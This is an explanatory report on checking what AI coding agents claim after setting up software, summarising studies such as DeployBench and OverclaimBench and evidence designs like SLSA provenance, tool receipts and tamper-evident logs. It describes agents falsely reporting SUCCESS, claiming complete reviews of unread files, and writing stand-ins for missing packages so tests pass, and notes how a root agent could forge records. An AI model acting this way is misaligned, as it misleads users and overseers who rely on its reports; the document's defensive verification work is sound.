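# Verifying what an AI agent reports after setting up a software environment

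## What an agent reports after setting up software

Environment setup means installing and configuring everything a program needs to run on a given machine or container, including a language runtime, libraries, system packages, drivers, sometimes a database, and the settings that connect them. Programmers used to do this by hand or with scripts, and many now give the job to an AI agent. When the agent stops, it writes a setup report stating what it installed, configured and tested, and whether it succeeded. The report may be all that the person who asked for the setup reads, and it can be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. Verifying a setup report means checking its claims against evidence that does not depend on the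 agent's word.

### The agent and its harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. OpenAI explains to developers that a model on its own can only propose shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the operating system to do something, such as install a package. Another program, called the harness, has to run each command and pass back the result. An agent is a model working inside a harness.

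*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle run by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a request to run a command or a message to the user. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This sometimes repeats hundreds of times. The cycle ends when the model sends a message without requesting another command. The main product of the work is usually the changes on the machine, and nothing in this basic cycle compares the final message with those changes.

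Some harnesses compare the agent's report with the actual setup. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts: the loop, the tools, management of the text the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. A limit on what the agent may do would satisfy that last condition, so a harness doesn't guarantee that anything has checked the report.

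An agent leaves three records: a plan and a report, which the model writes, and a log, which the harness records as the commands run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the three across 5,851 coding sessions and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Summaries are supposed to be short, but this means that most of what happened to the machine will be recorded only in the log, if at all.

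### One setup, step by step

Suppose someone wants to run a small program that reads scanned invoices and stores the totals in a database. They give an agent the source code and a clean machine.

The machine is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs as software on a physical one. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well agents set up software published with research papers, used fresh Google Cloud virtual machines with Ubuntu Linux 22.04 and 64 GB of memory. The other common choice is a container, which has its own files but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A container starts from an image, a packaged set of files. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started its agents from a base image for the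 container program Docker, with minimal prerequisites such as Python.

The agent starts by reading the instructions. *EnvPilot* (2026), a setup agent, is prompted to look first for the files that control the project's automated tests, because these often contain the most reliable setup steps. It then looks for the files that list dependencies, and finally for the README, the developers' introduction for human readers.

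The agent then chooses packages. A manifest lists the files or packages that should be present, usually with versions and digests (explained below). Python's requirements.txt is a simple manifest that may not specify exact versions. A lockfile is a manifest that fixes one version of every package, including the packages that other packages pull in. The JavaScript installer npm writes one called package-lock.json. If the project has no lockfile, the agent and the installer choose the versions, and two setups a month apart can install different software.

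The agent then installs the software, which takes few commands. In the DeployBench runs, installing made up about 4% of individual commands in successful runs and 5% in failed ones, while browsing the project's files made up more than half.

The installer can check each download by computing its digest, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes, and comparing it with the one in the lockfile. Under the widely used SHA-256 method, capitalising the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its digest from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

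The agent can also check a file's signature. The publisher computes the signature from the file, using a private key that only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the file hasn't changed since. For example, Ubuntu's publishers sign the index of their package archive, and Ubuntu's installer checks that signature before using the index.

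Something usually goes wrong. Kuang and colleagues sort the common errors into six groups:

- a dependency that does not install
- a mistaken command
- a wrong path or missing file
- steps in the wrong order
- incompatible versions
- everything else

The agent reads the error message, changes something and tries again. It may only need to add a system library, or it may alter the software itself. One agent in the DeployBench trials wrote a 52-line compatibility file and modified eight other source files to make a key-value store from 2011 compile on a modern system. The result built and passed the benchmark's check, but a reader of the report would want to know that the code differed from the version its developers had published.

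Once the packages are installed, the agent configures the program with the database's address and password, sets the folder where scans arrive, and starts the database service. It then runs a check, commonly a smoke test, which is a short run to see whether the program starts and does something sensible.

Wang and colleagues told their agents to finish by leaving a file stating SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED and why, along with the exact commands to repeat the smoke test, the expected output, and the versions of the operating system, compiler, Python and installed packages. Failure is an acceptable outcome. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), the setup agent delivers either a runnable container image or a structured account of the problems it met, and a human expert can take over from there.

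### The claims inside a report

For the invoice program, the agent might write something much shorter:

> The setup is complete. I installed Python 3.12 and all 41 packages in the lockfile. Every package came from its official publisher, and every download arrived intact. PostgreSQL is running on port 5432 and starts on boot. I ran the test suite and all 58 tests passed. The invoice reader is ready to use.

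PostgreSQL is the database program, and a port is the numbered channel through which other programs reach it. Yang and colleagues call the whole account a report and each checkable statement in it a claim. This invented report contains six kinds of claim, although it reads as one piece of good news, and different evidence is relevant to each kind.

| Kind of claim | Words in the report | Evidence that could settle it |
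|---|---|---|
| Which packages are present | "I installed Python 3.12 and all 41 packages in the lockfile" | A fresh inventory of the machine, compared with the lockfile |
| Whether their bytes are intact | "every download arrived intact" | Digests computed anew from the files, compared with digests from a trusted list |
| Who made them | "Every package came from its official publisher" | Signatures, plus provenance: a record of which source, builder and inputs produced each file |
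| How the machine is configured | "PostgreSQL is running on port 5432 and starts on boot" | The settings files, the list of running services, and a restart |
| Which commands ran | "I ran the test suite and all 58 tests passed" | The harness's log, with the full output of the command |
| Whether the requested task now works | "The invoice reader is ready to use" | A functional test: run the program on an invoice with known totals and examine what reaches the database |

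The log settles the fifth claim and is weak evidence for the others. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that marks every condition as one that the record of commands can settle or one that requires inspecting the delivered environment. The system never accepts or rejects a condition of the second kind on the record alone. For example, a log line showing that PostgreSQL started at two o'clock does not show that it is running at three.

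A configuration can show what an agent could have done, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes, but you need a record of the run to know what it did. For example, inspecting the finished machine will not show whether the agent ran the 58 tests.

Yang and colleagues examined a borderline case in which an agent reported that npm's install command had generated package-lock.json. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the install succeeded in the same folder, but nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because npm normally writes that file, while the researchers' automated detector flagged it. Either judgment is defensible for an old transcript. On a live machine, a verifier may as well check for the file, since that takes one command.

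A single sentence can also make two claims, one better supported than the other. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line shows that a check ran but not that it found no problems, and a later check found a formatting error. "I ran the test suite and all 58 tests passed" likewise claims both that the tests ran and that they passed, which is why the table calls for the full output.

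"Ready to use" is the hardest claim to check, mostly because it is vague. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets four requirements for a claim that an auditor can test: a stated policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. An auditor can tell that a claim such as "our agent is safe" fails these requirements without looking at any records. "Ready to use" has much the same problem until someone specifies which invoices the program must read and what counts as a correct total.

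### What a signature shows

Several kinds of document describe where software came from and what it contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. One example is a file in the standard SPDX format that names every library in a container image. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software between source code and user, compares an SBOM to the ingredient list on a food packet.

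A provenance record describes how a piece of software was produced. For a package built on GitHub's servers, it could link the finished file to the automated run that built it and the version of the source code used. An SBOM and a provenance record can each be an attestation, a signed statement that uses a digest to identify the file it describes. Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, was among the first public projects to adopt signed build attestations, according to GitHub's *Artifact Attestations is generally available* (2024).

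A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source, tools and instructions gets the same output, byte for byte. Tor Browser's developers build their releases this way, so outsiders can build the browser themselves and compare the result with the official download instead of taking the builder's word for it.

If the harness had signed the invented report above, a valid signature would show that the holder of the harness's key signed those exact words and that nobody has altered them since. It would not show that the report is true. The signature would verify even if no test had ever run, because the calculation uses the bytes of the statement and a key, not the state of the database. A reader would still need to decide whether to believe the signer.

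The same limit applies to signed software, because a producer who is dishonest from the start can still provide a genuine signature. SLSA does not directly address the threat from such producers. Its example is SpySheriff, malicious software that its makers offered as protection against spyware.

A verifier also has to check what the signed statement is about. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) describes a change to the company's checking tool, which used to report success if a file had any attestation. A user who wanted to know who built the file could therefore get a success result from an SBOM alone. The tool now looks for build provenance by default. GitHub warns in its documentation that an attestation still does not guarantee that software is secure. It links the software to its source code and build instructions, and the user has to decide which sources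 and builders are acceptable.

### Two questions to keep apart

Most of the evidence in the table helps show either whether the software is what it is said to be or whether it does what the user asked.

The files an agent installs can all have the right digests and valid signatures even if the user's experiment won't run. One DeployBench task was to prepare a machine for AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models by training few parameters. The agent installed the project's own library, tested it successfully on a toy model and reported SUCCESS. The benchmark then ran a small version of the experiment from the AdaLoRA paper, which stopped immediately because the huggingface_hub package was missing.

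In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that required a package they could not legitimately obtain. The agents usually wrote a stand-in for it, and the tests passed. Someone who looked only at the test results would have accepted an environment that lacked the required package.

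## How often setup reports are wrong

The AdaLoRA run was one of 255 in DeployBench, which probably gives the most direct evidence of how often agents say a setup works when it does not. At least 60 of those runs ended in a false success, meaning the agent claimed to have finished but the state of the environment contradicted the claim. At most 74 ended in a true success. Most other studies of agents' reports concern other coding work and count errors differently, so averaging their percentages into one error rate would be meaningless.

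### How DeployBench tested the reports

Wang and colleagues took 51 setup tasks from research published between 2008 and 2025: 25 in machine learning, 19 in computer systems and seven in scientific computing. For each task, the agent received a paper, its code, a fresh virtual machine and a time limit of between 10 and 60 minutes. Twenty-two tasks needed a graphics processor. Five required the agent to compile and start a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers prohibited Docker so agents could not reuse an environment someone else had packaged.

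After each run, a verifier that the agent had never seen ran a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as a single pass through the training data. The verifier first searched the output for common problems, including missing packages, failed compilation and crashes. If it found none, it used a check written for that task to see whether the experiment had produced the expected results. The search for common problems caught 82 of the 181 failures, and the task-specific check caught the other 99.

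A hidden verifier can also be wrong, for example by rejecting a working setup that put its output in an unexpected folder. To guard against this, the researchers wrote a reference setup for each of the 51 tasks and confirmed that they all passed on fresh machines. This shows that each task was possible, but the verifier could still have rejected working setups that differed from the reference.

Five models each attempted every task once in the same harness, OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest pass rate, 51.0%, and GPT-5.4-Mini the lowest, 7.8%. Together the models passed 74 of 255 runs (29%).

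Of the 181 failed runs, 79 ended because the agent ran out of time or steps, and the other 102 ended because the agent decided to stop. Of those 102 runs, the agent reported SUCCESS in 60, PARTIAL in 32, and neither in 10.

### What a SUCCESS report was worth

Someone who reads SUCCESS wants to know how likely it is that the setup works. The pass rate does not answer this, because it also covers runs that admitted a problem or never finished. The relevant figure is the share of SUCCESS reports that were true:

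true SUCCESS reports ÷ (true SUCCESS reports + false SUCCESS reports)

Based on the published counts, at most 55% of SUCCESS reports were true. Only 74 runs passed, so at most 74 of these reports were true, and at least 60 were false, which gives a maximum share of 74 ÷ (74 + 60).

This calculation makes two assumptions in the agents' favour. It assumes that every passing run reported SUCCESS, although at least one reported PARTIAL. It also assumes that no failed run left a SUCCESS report before hitting its limit. If some did, the true share was lower. (It takes the verifier's verdicts as correct, too, and errors there could move the figure either way.)

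A stricter version counts only the runs that the agent ended itself, which is closer to what a user faces after receiving a finished report. Of those runs, 59 passed, including the one that reported PARTIAL. So at most 58 SUCCESS reports were true and 60 were false, which means that at most 49% were true.

| Model | Runs passed, of 51 | False SUCCESS reports (at least) | SUCCESS reports that were true (at most) | The same, for runs the agent ended itself |
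|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 | 26 of 38 (68%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 | 24 of 29 (83%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 | 14 of 29 (48%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 11 | 6 of 17 (35%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 17 | 4 of 21 (19%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| All five | 74 | 60 | 74 of 134 (55%) | 58 of 118 (49%) |

The last column adds up to 59 of 119 rather than 58 of 118, because the published counts do not show which model wrote PARTIAL about a setup that passed.

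The 68% figure is for GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed the most tasks, and the 19% figure is for GPT-5.4-Mini, which passed the fewest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex, but a larger share of its SUCCESS reports may have been true. With so few reports per model, that difference could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek judged its own work better, because 22 of its 27 failures ran out of time or steps. With a longer limit, some of those runs might also have ended in SUCCESS reports, true or false.

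The 55% ceiling depends heavily on how hard the tasks were. In DeployBench, agents reported SUCCESS for about a third of broken setups (60 of 181). Suppose an agent keeps that rate on easier projects, where 90% of its setups succeed and it reports SUCCESS for all of those. About 96% of its SUCCESS reports would then be true, although it would be no better at noticing a broken setup. A user with a recent, well-maintained project can therefore expect SUCCESS reports to be true more often than the table suggests, but how much more often is unknown, since the one-third rate may not hold for easier work.

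Matter reports that tests of the setup system SetupX found gaps of 23 to 52 percentage points between common measures of success and independent verification.

### Reports on other coding work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, but on reviewing files rather than setting up software. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked agents to state how they had scoped the review. The researchers used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. Their standard was lenient, counting a file as opened if the record contained even one line found nowhere else in the collection.

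Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and failed to mention the unread files in another 27.5%. Overall, 622 of the 1,140 runs (55%) ended in a misleading report.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks long and demanding, partly because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent work.

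The best figure for ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues, who randomly sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to make public. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The researchers apply this rate only to their sample of early adopters working on public projects. They kept reports with unresolved claims in the total, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

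This 37% is not comparable with the DeployBench figure, because a report can be unfaithful even if all the requested work succeeded. For example, one agent in the study that found the 37% said that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14, when the real total was 10. If the work itself succeeded, DeployBench would still count a run with that kind of error as a true success. Some errors did take users time, however. When a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded response and execution time.

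*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 20,574 developer sessions. Some of those sessions come from SWE-chat, so the study is not independent of the 435 reports. It identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. That percentage is a share of these episodes, not of all sessions or reports, and it excludes false reports that nobody noticed.

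Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent overall, but a larger share of them involved inaccurate self-reports. False reports may have become more common, or other problems may just have declined faster.

Some studies have found much lower rates. In *AgentSWE* (2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues, a different team from DeployBench's, asked coding agents ("builders") to build or improve other agents. In nine of 61 final reports (15%), the builder claimed completions that its own records contradicted. This test is narrower than DeployBench's because a report can agree with everything the builder saw and still describe a product that fails. Many of the products did fail. On hidden tests of agents built from scratch, the best builder averaged 19.1 points out of 100.

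*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on a small project with a one-line instruction and a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. A short task leaves less to skip or forget, which may explain much of the difference from OverclaimBench.

### Why the reports were wrong

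These figures cover three situations. An agent may run a check that is weaker than the task, claim work it never did, or accurately report partial work that someone then counts as an error.

Most of the 102 DeployBench agents that stopped on a broken setup had some evidence that the software worked, but it came from an easier or different job, like the toy model in the AdaLoRA run. Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift. Before stopping, 86 of the agents had run a real script, program or training command from the project. The other 16 had done only something superficial, such as importing a library or printing a program's help text.

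The instructions may have contributed to the false reports. Agents were told to run a simple smoke test, not the paper's full experiments, while the verifier ran a shortened version of one of those experiments. An agent could therefore follow its instructions, pass its own test and still falsely report SUCCESS. But agents were also told that the user would later run experiments on the machine, so the goal was more than a passing smoke test.

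The same thing happens outside setup. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose code passed their own checks and then failed an independent evaluation. In one of the real sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

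OverclaimBench mainly covers claims about work that was never done. These seem to be less common in real sessions, at least among the errors that users catch. Yang and colleagues classified 339 unfaithful claims, all from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent's work had achieved, and only 13 misstated which actions it had taken. In one of the 13, the agent listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, including a button for which it had only imported the tooltip code.

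The harness's log can show that a command the agent reported running never ran. It helps much less when the command ran and passed but tested too little, or when it tested a stand-in the agent wrote for a missing package.

Accurate reports of partial work should not count as false reports. Wang and colleagues describe 92 of the 102 self-stopped failures as mismatches between report and verifier, but that number includes the 32 reports of PARTIAL. Leaving them out reduces the share from 90% to 59%. In one of the 32 runs, GPT-5.4-Mini was setting up the key-value store from 2011. It fixed the simpler incompatibilities but could not replace an obsolete library interface, and it correctly reported the still-broken setup as PARTIAL.

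Reports of PARTIAL were more reliable than reports of SUCCESS. Of the 33 runs in which an agent stopped by itself and reported PARTIAL, 32 failed the verifier. Only the two weakest models reported PARTIAL on a setup that failed. The stronger models, GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro, failed less often, but they reported SUCCESS each of the 32 times they stopped on a broken setup.

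### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those above, and their developers report progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. The card's summary gives no rate of false claims.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic asked its previous generation of models to summarise coding sessions in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%).

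The two results probably differ because Anthropic's test sessions contained visible failures, whereas an OverclaimBench agent had to keep track of files it had never opened. Broken setups can resemble either case, since a failed installation prints an error but a missing package may cause no error until something tries to use it. A model that reports visible failures honestly could therefore still write a false SUCCESS.

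In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags were not specific to false reports, so they are only indirect evidence that false reports have become rarer. On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

The evidence on Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, is thinner still. After a couple of days of testing, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tentatively concluded that the model overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although it took forbidden shortcuts much less often on most of the tests. In some runs, the numbers in the model's description of its solution differed materially from those in its code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice for when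 the model ends its turn before the work is done.

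## Setting expectations and collecting evidence the agent cannot alter

Most of the DeployBench agents that stopped on a broken setup had seen something work, but they had chosen what to try. A verifier can remove that choice by writing down expectations, which are statements of what must be true of the finished machine, before the agent starts. The verifier then needs evidence for or against each expectation from a record that the agent could not write or edit.

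### Turning a request into testable statements

"Set up the invoice reader" is too vague to test. To get from there to expectations, a verifier can take each thing the user wants and ask what observation would show that it is missing. For the invoice program described earlier, the result might be:

| What the user wants | Expectation, written before the agent starts |
|---|---|
| The invoice program | The source files match the version the user named, and the agent has changed none of them |
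| Its packages | All 41 packages in the lockfile are present with the listed versions and digests, and the program's Python environment holds nothing else except the installer |
| Genuine software | Every package comes from a publisher on a list the user has approved |
| A database | PostgreSQL accepts connections on port 5432 from this machine only, and does so again after a restart |
| Correct totals | For 20 invoices the user has chosen, all 20 totals in the database are right to the penny |
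| No improvising | If a package is unavailable, the agent stops and reports that, and writes no replacement |

The numbers in an expectation matter because, if it says only that the program reads invoices correctly, someone who sees 18 correct totals can decide afterwards that 18 is enough.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes starting every task with a file of this kind, called an intent specification. It lists the goals with measurable success conditions, the forbidden actions, any wider policies, and the events that should trigger extra oversight. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses a similar document, called a contract, which covers who authorised the work, what the agent may do, and for how long. The contract's identifier is its own digest. A user can apply that idea to an ordinary text file by computing its digest before the agent starts and storing both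 where the agent can't write. If anyone later loosens "all 20 totals" to "15 of 20", the digest will no longer match.

The agent should see most of the expectations, since it needs to know the versions and the port. It shouldn't see the 20 invoices, because it could then adjust the setup until those particular invoices worked.

### Why the agent's own list will not do

After a setup, an agent can easily list what it installed. In Python, `pip freeze` prints the name and version of each package in the environment. A verifier who compares the machine with that list will find that they match, whatever the agent installed. If the agent mistyped a package's name and installed a stranger's package instead, that package will be on both the machine and the list.

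SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification describes three ways to form expectations about a package. The source repository can define them, the package's producer can supply them, or the verifier can accept the first version as is and raise an alert when a later one differs. The agent's list can still support this last approach, known as trust on first use. Comparing the machine with the list will show whether it has changed since setup, but not whether the setup was correct.

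If the project's developers published a lockfile, the user can take the expected packages and versions from it. Otherwise, someone has to make one before the final setup. The user could choose compatible versions on a separate machine and review the result. Or the agent could do a trial setup and produce a lockfile for the user to review. The user would then discard the machine and have the agent start again with the versions fixed. The agent still proposes the versions in that case, but the user has accepted them before the final setup begins.

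SLSA also recommends some protection against an adversary acting alone to change the expectations, such as requiring two people to approve a change. Likewise, the agent may request a change but not make it. If version 2.1 of a library won't compile, the agent asks for a change, the user amends the file, and the amended file gets a new digest.

Expectations should mostly describe the finished machine and let the agent choose the steps. SLSA warns that a recorded list of commands is probably impractical to verify because the commands change with every build. It suggests keeping them in a file in the source repository and checking which repository the build used. Agents vary their commands even more than ordinary builds do. A user who cares about the exact steps can ask the agent for a setup script and have something other than the agent run it.

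### The agent as an untrusted build step

Hosted build services faced the question of who should write the record well before AI agents raised it. These services run commands supplied by customers, and those commands might be malicious, so the service can't trust any record they produce of what was built. SLSA addresses this by separating the customer's commands from the control plane, the part of the service that starts each job and that customers cannot alter. An agent that installs software should be treated like the customer's commands, so it shouldn't write the record of its own work.

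SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. The last column below applies them to an agent.

| Level | Main requirement | What an untrusted agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A provenance record exists, possibly incomplete and unsigned | Write or rewrite the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Forge the record by attacking the platform, which may be easy |
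| Build L3 | The platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps and isolates each build | Forge the record only by exploiting a flaw that most attackers could not |

An L1 record helps people catch honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge". A JSON file in which the agent lists its own steps would be about as trustworthy. L2 excludes builds on an individual's workstation, so an agent that sets up someone's laptop can't reach L2 however carefully it documents its work.

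At L2, SLSA requires the platform to have some control that stops customers from tampering with the record, but sets no minimum strength for it. At L3, the environment that runs the customer's commands must have no access to the signing key. Concurrent builds must not be able to influence one another, an earlier build must leave nothing behind that affects a later one, and no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.

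*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a slide deck from the software security organisation OWASP, gives a practical test for L3. A build fails the test if an attacker who had taken over the whole build job could still produce a trusted attestation, as they could if the job signs its own output. The same test works for agents. An agent that can run any command on a machine can probably find a signing key stored there and use it to sign any statement. The signature is then no better evidence than the agent's own report. The same is true of a signature from a harness that runs on the same machine under the same user account and keeps its key in a file.

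L3 has two exceptions that matter for environment setup. First, the build steps may supply the names and digests of the output files. This adds little risk, because a build step could already copy any file into the output. Second, SLSA calls for only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at L3, and at L2 it allows the customer's side to generate the list. A fully valid record may therefore omit a package that the agent installed partway through, which someone checking the setup would want to know about.

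L3 also does not require the commands themselves to be safe. SLSA limits it to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely, and a customer can still run a risky one. Suppose the agent writes a Dockerfile (a list of commands for building a container image) and a hosted L3 platform runs it. The provenance can show that the platform built this image from this Dockerfile, but it will be just as valid if one line of the Dockerfile downloads whatever script is at some web address that day.

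### Receipts for individual commands

A build record covers a whole job, but a claim such as "I ran the test suite" concerns one command. Several recent designs create a signed receipt every time an agent uses a tool. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the harness runs the tool, writes the receipt and keeps the key, so the model never has what it would need to forge one. Gupta's design is similar. Both include these fields, besides an identifier:

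- The tool's name, such as "shell" for a tool that runs terminal commands.
- A digest of the input. For a shell tool, this is a digest of the command's text. A reader needs the text as well, because nobody can work back from a digest to the command. The digest of `pip install -r requirements.txt` also covers only the name of the requirements file. The agent could have edited the file a second earlier, so a careful harness would record the file's own digest too.
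- A digest of the output. Anyone with a saved copy of the output can recompute this and see whether the copy has changed. If nobody saved the output, the digest is of little use. It covers the exit code only if the harness included the exit code in what it hashed.
- The time, according to the clock of whoever wrote the receipt.
- A signature over the other fields.

NabaOS receipts also contain the number of results and a few facts extracted from the output, which the system compares with what the model tells the user. Basu gives the signature as:

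signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier, tool, input digest, output digest, time; secret key)

That formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, even though Basu describes the signature as protecting the count. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change a count from 57 to 58 without invalidating the signature. Signing every field is an easy fix. A verifier who has the full output can also recount the results.

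Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated agent responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses, adding about 12 milliseconds per response. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls. Invented calls have no receipts, so the misses presumably come from matching free text to receipts. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

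Receipts are very good evidence of which actions an agent took, but few of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified were about the agent's actions. This is a bigger reservation about using receipts to check setup reports.

### Shared keys and third parties

Checking an HMAC signature requires the same secret key that created it, so anyone who can check signatures can also create them. This is fine when one person runs the harness and checks its receipts, but it fails in a dispute between people who share the key. Suppose a contractor's agent sets up the invoice machine, the contractor and the customer both hold the key, and they later disagree about whether the tests ran. A valid receipt shows an arbitrator only that someone with the key wrote it, which could be either of them. An arbitrator without the key can't check the receipt at all.

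A public-key signature avoids this problem because nobody needs the signing key to check it. In Gupta's design, a separate component called the Verifier Stack signs each receipt with its private key, so an arbitrator with the public key could confirm which component signed it. The arbitrator would still need to find out who controls that component, because a contractor who controls it could have signed a false receipt.

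### Receipts from the service that received the call

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that receipts signed by the harness cannot protect the agent's owner from a dishonest operator, because whoever operates the harness can make it sign anything. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent called signs the receipt instead. The service records the type of action, digests of the input and output, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time. It encrypts this record for the agent's owner, signs it and submits it to a public log designed so that nobody can alter old entries undetected.

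An attacker who steals a service's key can write any time into a receipt, but can't choose the time the log records for accepting it. Sello therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a receipt came before or after the service withdrew its key.

Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to the log. But getting services to take part is difficult. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and points out that services currently have little reason to join.

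Even if widely adopted, Sello would suit environment setup less well than payments. A package registry could sign a receipt for each download, but Sello ties receipts to an access token that the agent presents, and public registries such as PyPI don't require one for downloads. Most of the setup work also happens on the machine itself. When the agent compiles a library, edits a settings file or starts PostgreSQL, no outside service is involved that could sign a receipt.

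A set of genuine receipts can also be incomplete. Figuera gives the example of a log operator who returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten passes every check. A harness can reduce this problem for its own receipts by numbering them consecutively. This exposes gaps in the middle of the sequence, but not receipts missing from the end.

When someone runs the harness on their own computer, the operator and the owner are the same person, so harness receipts are probably good enough. Service receipts are worth having when another company runs the agent.

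### What exit code 0 proves

Suppose a receipt shows that the agent ran `pip install -r requirements.txt` and that the command returned exit code 0. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 means success by convention. If the harness and its key are sound, the receipt proves that the harness submitted that exact text at about the recorded time and received the recorded output and exit code.

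An exit code of 0 from `pip install` does not prove that pip installed anything. If a package with the right name and a suitable version is already there, pip prints "Requirement already satisfied" and returns 0. That package might be a stand-in that the agent wrote earlier. The `pip` command itself might also be a script that the agent put in place of the real program.

An exit code of 0 may not come from pip. In `pip install -r requirements.txt || true`, the `|| true` makes the line return 0 whether or not the installation worked. In `pip install -r requirements.txt | tee install.log`, `tee` saves a copy of the output, and the shell normally returns the exit code of `tee` instead of pip's. Programmers use both for innocent reasons, but a verifier should read the full command and its output before relying on the exit code.

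The receipt also doesn't show what happened next. The agent could have removed a package with a later command, which would have its own receipt, or through a background process that an earlier command had started, which would not. Basu's system writes one receipt for each tool call, and a single call can run a script that makes hundreds of changes. Rhodes and Kang treat a complete record as an assumption about how people deploy the system, which cryptography can't guarantee. They propose giving one component the only credentials that can change anything, so that every change has to pass through it. That is hard to arrange when setting up an environment, because agents usually need a root shell (a command line with full administrative rights) to install system packages.

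Root access also weakens any recorder on the same machine. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a recorder for agents that run on personal computers. It adds less than 1.3 milliseconds to a typical action, and its log makes later edits detectable. But Zhang notes that someone with root access could stop the recorder, alter its storage and rebuild the log, and the design does not cover that case. This limit is reasonable for an ordinary office assistant, but an agent that installs system software often has root access.

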